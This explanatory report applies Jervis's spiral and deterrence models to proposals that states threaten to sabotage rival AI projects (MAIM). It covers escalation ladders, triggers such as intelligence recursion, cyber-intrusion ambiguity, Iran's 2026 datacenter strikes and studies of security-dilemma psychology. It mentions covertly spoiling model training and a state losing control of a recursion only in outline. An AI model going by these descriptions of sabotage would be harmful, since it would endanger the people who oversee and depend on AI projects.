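# Threats to Sabotage AI Projects: The Spiral Model and the Deterrence Model

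## What do the spiral model and the deterrence model claim?

The spiral model and the deterrence model are opposing accounts of how wars start, and therefore of how threats affect the states that face them. According to the deterrence model, war starts when an aggressor thinks its opponents are weak, so firmness keeps the peace. In the spiral model, states that want only to be safe frighten each other into hostility that leads to war, and firmness makes the hostility worse. The American political scientist Robert Jervis set out the contrast in the third chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He wrote during the Cold War, when Americans were arguing over whether to arm against the Soviet Union or conciliate it, but the contrast applies to any threat one state makes to restrain another.

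One such threat concerns artificial intelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the fear that the first state to control superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate the rest. They argue that rivals would sabotage any bid for such dominance before it succeeded, by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by strikes on datacenters, and that expecting this can keep states from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state makes a sabotage threat when it declares itself ready to disable a rival's AI project in this way. MAIM relies on the deterrence model being the right one for the threatened state.

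### How each model gets to war

In the deterrence model, conflict starts when a state with large ambitions makes a demand and its opponent gives way in the hope of satisfying it. The ambitious state learns that pressure works and demands more. When the opponent finally warns that it will fight, it has backed down every time before, so the ambitious state ignores the warning and goes too far. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout that condenses Jervis's chapter, identifies two misjudgments in this sequence. The opponent wrongly expects concessions to improve the ambitious state's behaviour, and the ambitious state then wrongly expects the opponent's later threats to be empty. The model's remedy is to refuse early and clearly.

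In the spiral model, conflict starts when one state punishes another, or threatens to, expecting better behaviour. The second state, frightened or angered, widens its aims or becomes readier to use force to defend them. The first state concludes that it was too mild and makes a harsher threat, and the cycle repeats. Two governments with only small differences can end up at war this way. Both sides may repeatedly make the same mistake of believing that punishment will bring compliance. The remedy is conciliation, or at least an attempt at it before making threats.

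(The handout supplies the name "deterrence model"; Jervis in 1976 wrote simply of "deterrence". When Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, went over the ground again, he spoke of a World War II model and a spiral or World War I model, which shows where each idea came from.)

Jervis thought the two models could both be right. A hawk and a dove arguing about Moscow in 1980 could agree that threats restrain aggressors and alarm the fearful, while disagreeing about the Soviet Union. Jervis called the quarrel "a dispute about the states' intentions". The two sides differ over what the adversary wants, what it would sacrifice and risk to get it, and how it would take a threat or a kindness. Even if someone found that threats in general work six times in ten, that would not settle the argument.

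Evidence about intentions is hard to find. Jervis (2001) points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that the same hostile act can come from the hope of gain or the fear of loss. If conduct alone revealed the motive, governments would presumably notice when they were frightening each other and act to reduce the fear. The British discussed asking Hitler directly about his intentions, and the United States did ask Stalin soon after the Second World War. Reading an adversary's private telegrams would be better, but an adversary who knew they were being read could write them to influence the reader. Jervis therefore wanted policies that would not fail disastrously if a government misjudged its adversary's intentions, but he admitted that nobody had fully worked out how to design them.

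### The security dilemma

The spiral model, unlike the deterrence model, can explain conflict without an aggressor because of the security dilemma, in which what one state does to be safer makes another less safe. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* gives the usual examples of building armaments, putting forces on alert and forming alliances. Each can be purely defensive in purpose but still leaves the neighbours more exposed.

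The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. He started from the fact that no authority stands above states. A group with no protector has to worry about attack, so it gathers power. Its power makes other groups less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and their preparations confirm the first group's fear. This can happen even if no group wants anything that belongs to another.

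The British historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at much the same idea at the same time by studying past wars. In a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he observed that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins. Historians writing long afterwards often find that each side was half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, and that behind both lay what he called "a terrible predicament". He claimed that in certain situations ordinary greed and stubbornness are enough to produce a catastrophe, without any special criminal. He was the more pessimistic of the two founders. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article about Herz, Butterfield argued in his 1951 book *History and Human Relations* that statesmen had no prospect of overcoming the suspicion that drives the process.

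Jervis made the idea more exact. He argued that even a government certain of its neighbour's good will today cannot rule out a change of leader or of mind tomorrow, and cannot bind its own successors to peace. It therefore arms as a precaution, but this also gives it the means to threaten others, who infer that it has hostile intentions. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argues that the dilemma is weaker when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. If both conditions hold, a state can protect itself without alarming others. If attack has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike, even a contented state has reason to behave like an aggressor.

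The spiral model is ambiguous about what keeps a spiral going. Each government may wrongly think the other hostile, in which case better information would calm them both. Or both may see the situation accurately and still be unable to trust the future. In lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera prefers to keep the name "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception, and to treat the tragic kind that comes from competition for security as something else. The distinction matters in practice because explanation and diplomacy can cure a misunderstanding but may do little for two states that already understand each other. Jervis writes of a "deep" security dilemma for the hardest cases, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but technology, shifting power or their own standards of safety prevent that bargain.

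### Four combinations

To combine the models, it helps to distinguish two types of state. A security-seeking state wants only to keep itself safe and would accept the status quo if it felt secure. A greedy state wants to gain at others' expense even when nobody threatens it. The term "greedy" is from the political scientist Charles Glaser, who also noted that a state can be both greedy and insecure. Pairing each type of state with each of the two basic policies gives four outcomes.

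| | The other state threatens | The other state conciliates |
|---|---|---|
| **The target is greedy** | It holds back, if it believes the threat and values its gains less than it fears the cost. | It infers weakness, demands more and disbelieves later warnings. |
| **The target is security-seeking** | It takes the threat as proof of hostility, arms or hardens its position, and a spiral begins. | Its fear subsides and it may reciprocate. |

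The deterrence model describes the upper row and the spiral model describes the lower one. The policy that works in one model backfires in the other.

*A greedy target that meets conciliation* describes the 1930s as most people remember them. Britain and France let Hitler rearm and gave him the Sudetenland at Munich in 1938. Six months later he occupied the rest of the Czech lands. Britain then guaranteed Poland's security, but through the summer of 1939 Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. These events closely follow the sequence in the deterrence model, including the final warning that came too late to be credible.

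A greedy target should stop when threatened, and Stalin's conduct before the Korean War suggests that some do. Although Western leaders took the North Korean invasion of 1950 as evidence that Stalin would run high risks to expand, Jervis reads the Soviet documents as showing that he approved it only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. If Jervis is right, a clear American commitment beforehand might have prevented the invasion, but we can't know.

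The years before 1914 became the standard example of what happens when a security-seeking target is threatened. Germany saw France, Russia and Britain drawing together and feared encirclement, while its neighbours saw a powerful, restless state building a fleet and an army. Each side's precautions looked to the other like preparations for attack, and military planners everywhere overrated the advantage of striking first. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis later applied the same reasoning to nuclear proliferation. He argues that if a government wants the bomb mainly because it fears the United States, sanctions and threats will probably increase its drive to get one, because they confirm that the United States is a danger.

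*A security-seeking target that meets conciliation* has no equally famous example, perhaps because historians write less about wars that were avoided, but Berlin comes close. On one of Jervis's readings, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev pressed the West there around 1960 to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and East Germany from collapsing. Neither aim threatened a vital American interest, and agreements in the 1970s largely granted both. If this reading is right, better statesmanship could have prevented both the Berlin crises and the Cuban missile crisis.

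### What the standard cases do and do not support

The models fit the two wars they are named after less well than the table implies, and Jervis was among the first to say so.

Deterrence would probably not have prevented war with Hitler, although the 1930s supply the best-known argument for it. That argument assumes that firmness could have stopped Hitler, and Jervis did not believe it could. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought earlier and on better terms, but they would still have fought, because each side preferred war to the concessions that peace required. Jervis noted that almost the only portrait of Hitler that makes him deterrable is by the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who described an opportunist whom Western acquiescence misled. The 1930s do support the more modest claim that concessions to a greedy state are wasted and lose time for the side that makes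 them.

Historians disagree even about which row of the table the Germany of 1914 belongs in. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued that its leaders made a deliberate grab for world power. An essay in Mises Daily recounts that Butterfield rejected this and stressed Germany's justified fear of a growing Russia. British officials had the same argument at the time. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office wrote a memorandum warning of German ambitions, and Thomas Sanderson wrote a rebuttal. Jervis concluded eight decades later that we still cannot be sure whether British policy was right. He added that even if Germany had no wish to dominate, it was strong and erratic enough to be a menace, and Britain could not have let it win another European war.

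Rising hostility is not in itself evidence of a spiral, either. American and Japanese moves grew steadily harsher through the 1930s, until the oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later, but Jervis denied that the spiral model explains this escalation. He argued that Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, that the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance, and that their threats mostly revealed an existing conflict. When he returned to the case in *Psychology and Security*, he made it harder to classify by adding that Japan's expansion was partly motivated by fear. Japan wanted an empire partly for the raw materials it thought it would need in a future war with the West.

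A state like that fits neither row of the table. Conciliation cannot reassure it, because only other people's territory would make it feel safe, and Jervis thought appeasing it was in practice as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. The handout from MIT OpenCourseWare likewise allows for situations in which threats and concessions both work, and for others in which neither does. The table is still useful, because Jervis claimed only that the two models summarise two sets of dynamics and are approximations of the wars behind them, and because the difficult cases are difficult mostly when motives are mixed or unknown.

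### Attacks that come from fear

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from growing stronger, when no attack by that rival is imminent. It launches a preemptive attack because it believes the rival is about to attack.

Both pressures existed in 1914. The general belief that whoever moved first would win gave governments a reason to preempt once the July crisis became severe. German leaders also thought their position was getting worse and that they would soon be unable to win quickly, which gave them a reason for preventive war. Jervis judged that this might have been enough to cause a war even without any pressure to preempt. The sabotage envisaged under MAIM is preventive, as Hendrycks and colleagues say, but a target that expects it soon has a motive to preempt.

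### A threat needs a promise

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who did much to found nuclear strategy, showed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat has two parts, the warning and the assurance. The assurance is the promise, often unspoken, that the threatened party will come to no harm if it complies. A gunman who says he will shoot if you take another step deters you only if you also believe he will hold fire when you stand still. If you expect to be shot either way, you may as well run or rush him.

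A little arithmetic makes the point sharper. Suppose a target puts the chance of attack at *p* if it carries on with a forbidden project and at *q* if it stops. An attack would cost it *L*, and stopping means giving up something worth *G*. Leaving everything else aside, it does better to stop when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *G*.

With *p* at 0.8, *q* at 0.1, *L* at 100 and *G* at 40, the left side is 70, which exceeds *G*, so the target stops. If the target then loses faith in the promise and *q* rises to 0.6, the left side falls to 20 and the target continues, even though the threat is as credible and painful as before. A harsher threat can even backfire if its harshness persuades the target that the threatener intends to attack even if the target stops.

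The two models also differ in what the threatened state doubts. In the deterrence model, a greedy state that misjudges its opponent doubts the threat. It sets *p* too low, and more firmness corrects the error. In the spiral model, a frightened state fully believes the threat but doubts the assurance, so it sets *q* high, and more firmness raises it further.

Even a threatener who means the promise may have trouble communicating it. In a 1953 paper that Jervis quotes, American intelligence analysts estimated how the Communist powers would respond to military pressure for an armistice in Korea. The analysts thought the Communists would probably agree if they faced a clear choice between concessions and heavy losses *before* any new operations began. But the analysts expected that it would be very difficult to make the choice clear beforehand, and that once operations had started, the Communists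 would find it harder to give way because their prestige would be at stake.

### Where a sabotage threat belongs

A sabotage threat belongs in the left-hand column of the table by definition. The row depends on the target, chiefly on how the target sees itself. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout stresses that threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state is only testing whether anyone has noticed. A state that believes its aims are legitimate will feel wronged by the same threat, even if an impartial judge would call that state the aggressor.

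The MAIM proposal fits parts of both models. It directs sabotage at an "aggressive bid" for dominance, which is how the deterrence model describes a rival's behaviour. But Hendrycks and colleagues also write that states compete to protect themselves and not to dominate, which fits the spiral model. A government that is racing to build superintelligence because it fears what a rival would do with it will not consider itself aggressive. If that same rival threatens to wreck its datacenters, the government could see the threat as a warning it can heed by stopping, or as proof that it was right to race.

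## What does a threat to sabotage AI projects tell the state it is aimed at?

A foreign ministry that learns of a threat will ask who is making it, what they would do and when, and what they offer a state that complies. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, deals with some of these questions much better than others.

The threat does not commit any government to act. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. They deny calling for attacks and compare themselves to Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. But they go beyond description by advising states to build up the means of sabotage and to make their readiness known. Careful foreign officials would treat the paper as evidence of what some well-connected Americans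 think. If Washington ever adopted the idea, though, they would go back to the paper to work out what the threat meant.

### What the proposal threatens

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible attacks by severity on an escalation ladder. They want rivals to learn the rungs in advance so that nobody mistakes a small attack for the start of a large one. The first two columns below follow their ladder. This report adds the third, which follows from the nature of each attack.

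| Rung | What the threatener does | What the target would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathers details of the project and reads its developers' messages | Nothing, or an intrusion with no clear purpose |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoils the training of a model, or steals it | Disappointing results, or hardware that fails more than usual |
| Overt cyberattack | Disables a datacenter or its power supply over computer networks | Damage that somebody has plainly caused |
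| Physical attack | Strikes datacenters or the power plants that serve them | An armed attack |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many datacenters, or threatens things unrelated to AI | The start of a general conflict |

The authors think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. But the most severe step they describe leads onto the "existing escalation ladders" between states, which end in nuclear war if both states are nuclear powers. So the target cannot assume it is risking only a computing project.

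The threatened state may have to worry about the top rung more than MAIM's proponents intend. David Abecassis distinguishes two kinds of deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Deterrence by denial convinces a state that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that it will suffer for the attempt even if the project succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial, which strategists often consider less escalatory. But Abecassis expects sabotage only to delay a large AI project, since developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model and replace damaged machines. If he is right, a state that wants to stop a rival's project for good will have to threaten punishment.

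### What would trigger it

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the trigger for sabotage differently in different passages. In the paper's abstract it is a bid for dominance, and whether an action counts as one depends on what the target intends. Elsewhere it is an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research and development carried out wholly by AI systems. They ask the reader to imagine ten thousand copies of an AI that does excellent research at a hundred times human speed. Even if research overall went only ten times faster than today, a decade of progress would fit into a year. The state running the recursion might come to dominate all others or might lose control of the result, and either outcome would endanger its rivals.

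The authors also write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". This condition is much broader, because a state could meet it just by having better companies than its rivals, even if it had no wish to dominate and no recursion was under way.

A government could comply with a ban on recursion if it knew what the ban covered. Proving that it isn't seeking dominance would be much harder. If a large lead is enough to provoke sabotage, a state that is ahead can avoid it only by slowing down or sharing what it has.

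### What the target gets for complying

The paper is less specific about the assurance than about the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, such as datacenters that only run AI services for consumers. They suggest that a state which opens its datacenters to inspection "lowers the risk of blanket sabotage", which is weaker than a promise to leave a compliant state alone. In the longer run they hope for a slow recursion under international supervision, with the benefits shared by negotiation, but they don't say who would supervise it or what would happen if the negotiations failed.

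An official in Beijing would also notice that the authors want to "ensure that the broader Western world remains at the forefront". On a suspicious reading, the bargain requires China to give up its chance of overtaking the United States and accept its present place.

A Chinese reader could also reasonably take the argument more generously, as a warning to American politicians. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns against a proposed "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in the United States, on the grounds that China would not sit idle while it went ahead. This is the paper's main example of a project that invites sabotage, and the restraint is supposed to bind Washington as well.

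### Deterrence or prevention

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as deterrence, and they write in their conclusion that a state seeking a monopoly on power can expect a "retaliatory response". But in the abstract they call the same response "preventive sabotage". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe MAIM as preventive, telling critics that it "represents AI preemption" and "doesn't depend on retaliation". They compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

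The two descriptions are compatible up to a point. A threat to stop a project by force can deter a state from starting it, and carrying out the threat is prevention. But preventive sabotage is harder for the target to foresee than retaliation, because a state knows whether it has done what would provoke retaliation but has to guess what a rival expects it to be able to do in a year's time.

Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage preemption and self-defence because they regard any rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to other states' survival. They point out that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. This is plausible, but a security-seeking state that reads the argument will learn that rivals may sabotage its project even if its intentions are good. It may also wonder why it should believe the threatening state's promises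 if, by the same argument, that state has no reason to believe the promises it receives in return.

### Where the line is

Abecassis doubts that a recursion is a firm enough trigger, although it seems the firmest of them because it refers to an activity and not to a motive. AI takes over research gradually, so a state can approach full automation without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack. Abilities also improve together, so a model built to be the best programmer is likely to be better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can make a finished model more capable with further training and better tools. A foreign government has to follow all this from a distance. Abecassis also argues that the scheme is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat to win inspections, but the threatening state needs inspections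 to know when to carry it out.

He presents these mostly as problems for the threatener, but they are just as serious for the target. If AI systems designed and ran every experiment in a laboratory and a few people approved the results, two governments could honestly disagree about whether that was human-led research or a recursion.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion can serve as a line. They expect one to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond, whereas Abecassis thinks it might move too fast. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't specified how destructive, and no rival has tested them. Laws also restrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks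 and Khoja concede that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to work, and they want governments to keep talking so that the lines become clearer.

Hendrycks and Khoja's examples support their case less than they suppose. Any state can stay well away from the American threshold by not attacking the power grid, and it gives up very little by doing so. AI research is different because companies routinely use AI to improve AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja write that most of the leading companies are planning for a recursion. A state that wanted to stay well away from an unspecified threshold would therefore have to give up a good deal of legitimate work. The legal comparison has a different weakness. People can accept a word like "reasonable" partly because a court, rather than their opponent, decides what it means.

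Ambiguity about what would trigger an attack may also make a greedy state hold back, since a smaller step than it expected could bring one, but it may lead a security-seeking state to conclude that no level of restraint is safe. If talks fail, Hendrycks and Khoja write, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed". The target might then learn where the line was only when its own project was attacked.

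### Who decides that the target has crossed it

MAIM has no court or inspectorate to judge between the two sides. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk".

This weakens the assurance, because a promise from one government does not bind the others. Suppose that a state complies fully, and that each of its rivals has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly concluding that it hasn't and attacking. If the rivals judge independently, the chance that at least one of them attacks is

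1 − 0.9ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of rivals. With three rivals it is about 27 percent, and with five about 41 percent. More rivals also make an attack likelier if the state defies the threat, but once that is nearly certain, each additional rival mostly adds to the danger of complying. Real governments share intelligence and copy each other's judgments, so the true figures could be lower or higher. The direction is still bad for the target.

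The most frightened rival may also have the strictest standard. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They treat this as a danger of any race to superintelligence, and one that MAIM would reduce. Perhaps it would, but a target that met the United States' standard would still have to meet Russia's.

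Inspections could reduce honest mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI systems that examine a datacenter and report only whether it is complying, without revealing trade or military secrets. Rivals would then have better evidence, but each would still decide for itself what the evidence meant. Inspections might also leave the target more exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a stable arrangement as one that keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other", and a target that doubts the promise will notice that it is being asked to be both.

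### Preparations that look like an attack

A state needs the means to carry out a threat before it can make the threat credible. This is fairly simple for a missile strike, because the missiles already exist and everyone knows it, but cyberattacks usually require preparation inside the target's networks.

The American scholar Ben Buchanan described the resulting problem in his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. Breaking into a well-defended network and learning how it works can take months, so a government that may want to attack in a crisis has reason to break in long before the crisis begins. Governments also break into foreign networks for defense, for example to learn what attacks a rival is planning. A state that discovers an intruder often cannot tell whether the intrusion is meant for attack or defense, because the access that lets a spy copy files may later let a saboteur delete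 them. If that state responds with intrusions of its own, the resulting security dilemma is particularly hard to escape, because neither side can easily choose preparations that look defensive.

Buchanan was writing about networks in general, but his argument fits MAIM closely. Espionage and sabotage are separate rungs on the ladder, and the thresholds between them are supposed to prevent misunderstanding. But the target may be unable to tell one from the other from inside its own network. A team that finds foreign code in a training cluster won't know whether it was put there to spy, to make sabotage possible later, or to begin an attack.

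The proposal would also produce more such discoveries. Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects, and suggest measuring success partly by the number of serious undisclosed software flaws that could disable a major project. Hendrycks and Khoja add that military cyber commands need little reason to prepare attacks on AI datacenters, since preparing disruptions is their job even when little is at stake. If so, the intrusions would happen with or without MAIM. But a declared threat changes how the target interprets them, because a state that might otherwise have suspected theft of commercial secrets has been told to expect sabotage.

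Secrecy makes it hard for the threatener to clarify what its threat means. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to be common knowledge, but a threatener that revealed how it would disable a datacenter would show the defenders what to repair. The target therefore hears a general claim of readiness and occasionally finds an unexplained intrusion. Secrecy also makes mild sabotage a poor signal. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use it to communicate growing discomfort, but they also hold that MAIM works even if nobody can attribute the sabotage. A state that doesn't know who damaged its project, or whether anyone did, can't know which activity it is supposed to stop.

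### Threats that a government has made

In April 2025, Abecassis asked why no one saw states threatening or sabotaging each other's AI progress, apart from export controls. A year later, Iran was openly threatening AI datacenters, though for other reasons.

The attacks on datacenters came before the most explicit threats. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that on 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which studies datacenter reliability, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain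 site was targeted deliberately, to establish what such centres did for the enemy's military. Fortune (2026) notes that the American military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including its use of Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions.

On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) named eighteen companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, and accused American technology and AI firms of helping to find targets for assassination. The IRGC threatened to act against one of the companies' facilities for each further assassination in Iran, starting at 8 p.m. on 1 April, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. It told employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometre to evacuate.

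The IRGC said on 2 April that it had struck an Oracle datacenter in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that Dubai's media office denied the Oracle strike. The evidence for the Bahrain strike is stronger. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, lists a missile strike on 1 April on the headquarters of a Bahraini telecommunications company that hosts Amazon equipment. The conflict monitor ACLED (2026) also records a hit on a datacenter in Bahrain in the week before the ceasefire of 8 April.

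In the same days, Iran's military threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion complex that OpenAI and its partners are building near Abu Dhabi. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes a video that showed the site from above and singled it out by name for the first time. An Iranian spokesman warned that if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, energy and technology sites in the region with American shareholders would face "complete and utter annihilation", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Threatens to Bomb $30B Stargate AI Datacenter in the UAE*.

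Iran kept up the threats after the ceasefire. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, repeated them in October in an interview on Iranian state television (PressTV, 2026, *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets*). On 30 November he told CNN that if the United States attacked again, Iran could set off the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by hitting datacenters in the Middle East (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, thought the warning was also meant to make Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha urge Washington not to attack (Wen, 2026, *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉*, in China's Global Times).

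These were real government threats against AI infrastructure, and Iran carried out at least part of one. They were not MAIM, because none was triggered by progress in AI. Iran threatened datacenters because they were valuable, close by and, it believed, served its enemies' forces. It wanted to stop a war, while a state at the top of the MAIM ladder threatens other assets to stop an AI project.

The difference makes Iran's threats easier to understand. Everyone can see whether an air strike on a power plant has happened. Iran's implied promise not to strike unless America attacks is equally clear. Iran has less reason to trust what it hears from Washington. Wen, citing Axios, relates that on 29 November Trump opposed a new attack until Israel had a stable government. Axios also recalled that on the day before the February strikes Trump had claimed to be undecided, although he had already given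 the order.

The Emirates kept their plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus, of which Stargate UAE is the first phase, but began to revise the design. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that six people familiar with the matter described the redesign to Reuters. It would probably spread most of the campus across several sites, add air defences and put some of the campus underground, with the most sensitive facilities possibly inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the redesign was to being final, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

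The redesign is a response to actual missiles as well as to threats, so we can't tell from it what a threat alone would have done. But it complicates the MAIM proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their datacenters, because a fortified project is harder for rivals to stop, and they warn that even rumours of fortification can cause alarm. The Emirates have an obvious defensive reason to disperse and bury their datacenters, but doing so would also protect an American-backed AI project from anyone else who might want to sabotage it.

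## Why do states assume that rivals can see their threats are defensive?

A government that makes a threat for defensive reasons knows its reasons and easily forgets that its rival does not. Butterfield described this mistake in 1951, in a passage that Jervis later quoted. Butterfield wrote that someone caught in this kind of fear feels it vividly but "cannot enter into the other man's counter-fear". He knows that he wants only guarantees of his own safety, but he forgets that the other man cannot see inside his mind and so can never be as sure of this as he is.

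Jervis explained how this failure of imagination leads to a spiral. Leaders who believe that a rival knows they are harmless cannot attribute its weapons to fear, so they conclude that it has hostile plans. He cited John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, who said that Khrushchev did not need to be convinced of American good intentions because he already knew that the United States was not an aggressor. Anyone who believed that would see new Soviet missiles as evidence of Soviet ambition.

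A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this belief. Suppose a threatener thinks a rival is equally likely to be greedy or security-seeking, and then learns that the rival is burying its datacenters. It expects a greedy state to do this eight times in ten. If it assumes that a security-seeking rival would know it was safe, it might expect such a state to dig only one time in ten. The chance that the rival is greedy then rises from 50 percent to

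0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89 percent.

If the threatener instead allows that a security-seeking rival might be frightened, and would dig seven times in ten, the answer is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53 percent.

The threatener has seen the same tunnels in both cases, but it is nearly certain that it faces an aggressor in the first and has learned almost nothing about its rival's intentions in the second.

### Why the mistake comes easily

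People tend to explain their own actions by their circumstances and other people's actions by their character. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College study of how Americans and Chinese judge each other, describes an experiment in which Americans assumed that a speaker believed a political argument even though the speaker had been paid to make it. Governments do the same. During a truce in Vietnam in 1967, American policymakers took the presence of North Vietnamese troops in the south as a sign of continued aggression. They did not consider that Hanoi could draw the same conclusion about the United States, which was sending in more troops and supplies of its own at the time.

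Jervis described a related habit of seeing a rival as more unified and deliberate than it is. Officials see every day how much of their own government's behaviour comes from compromise, delay and departments that don't talk to each other. But they see only the results of a rival's decisions, which are easy to interpret as parts of a plan. They also tend to attribute a rival's unwelcome acts to its ambitions, when some are responses to their own government's actions.

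This habit could make a sabotage threat look worse than intended. Suppose that Chinese officials read an essay by three private Americans recommending sabotage, hear of new export controls on chips, and find an intruder in a laboratory's network. They could easily see these as parts of one American campaign, even though the people responsible might never have met.

Haste probably makes this worse. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Joshua Kertzer argue in *Shooting from the Hip* that people adopt the deterrence model when they judge by instinct, while careful thought tends to lead them towards diplomacy. Their evidence comes from an experiment under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, an analysis of texts by American Cold War officials and a case study of Ronald Reagan. If they are right, a government that believes a rival is weeks from superintelligence will be especially inclined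 towards firmness.

Some of the psychology varies between cultures. Abbe reports that East Asian observers more readily take account of a person's situation, and that Chinese newspapers explained murders by circumstances more than American ones did. In one test, participants had to follow instructions from someone who could see only some of the objects in front of them. American students failed to allow fully for the other person's view in 24 percent of trials, while Chinese students almost never did. These findings are weak evidence that Chinese officials are better at understanding American fears, because working out what somebody can see is much easier than working out what a hostile government believes. British and Taiwanese participants also did about equally well on a similar test, and a comparison of Americans and Chinese on twelve mental tasks found very few differences.

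### Does it help to imagine the rival's point of view?

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), by Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, tested whether people can ease the dilemma by putting themselves in the other side's place. The study ran matching survey experiments on the public in China and the United States. It found the kind of thinking that drives the security dilemma in both countries, especially among the Chinese respondents, which is the reverse of what the cultural studies would suggest. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but it often led them to favor escalation.

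*Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) notes that the effect of trying to see an adversary's perspective depended on what people already believed about the adversary. This makes sense, because someone who thinks the other country is aggressive and tries hard to see the world as it does will imagine the thoughts of an aggressor.

Landau-Wells's own experiment, on 839 Americans, tested whether people who try to understand what others fear get it right. Half rated how much they saw climate change or illegal immigration as a source of nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss. The other half guessed how people worried about the issue would answer. Guessers who also considered the issue dangerous did better than chance. Guessers who did not landed within the range of real answers less often than random guesses would have, although their wrong guesses were closer than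 random ones. They seem to have been trying, but with a mistaken idea of what worried people think.

The experiment was about climate change and immigration, not military threats. Nobody in it had a reason to deceive anyone either, but that makes the result more worrying, because a foreign ministry has to do the same task with worse information and an adversary that may be lying.

Reminding people of reasons for calm may not help much either. In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that theorists expect to ease the dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the two countries, nuclear weapons, and how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these readily reduced the perception of threat.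 The result for the fourth prompt is the most discouraging, because that prompt is more or less Butterfield's argument.

All these experiments tested ordinary citizens. The officials who decide whether to sabotage a datacenter know more and have advisers. But when Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and the public, he found that political scientists had exaggerated the gap between them. In three further experiments, he and his colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices. So a cabinet could well make the same mistakes, though the surveys don't measure how often cabinets do.

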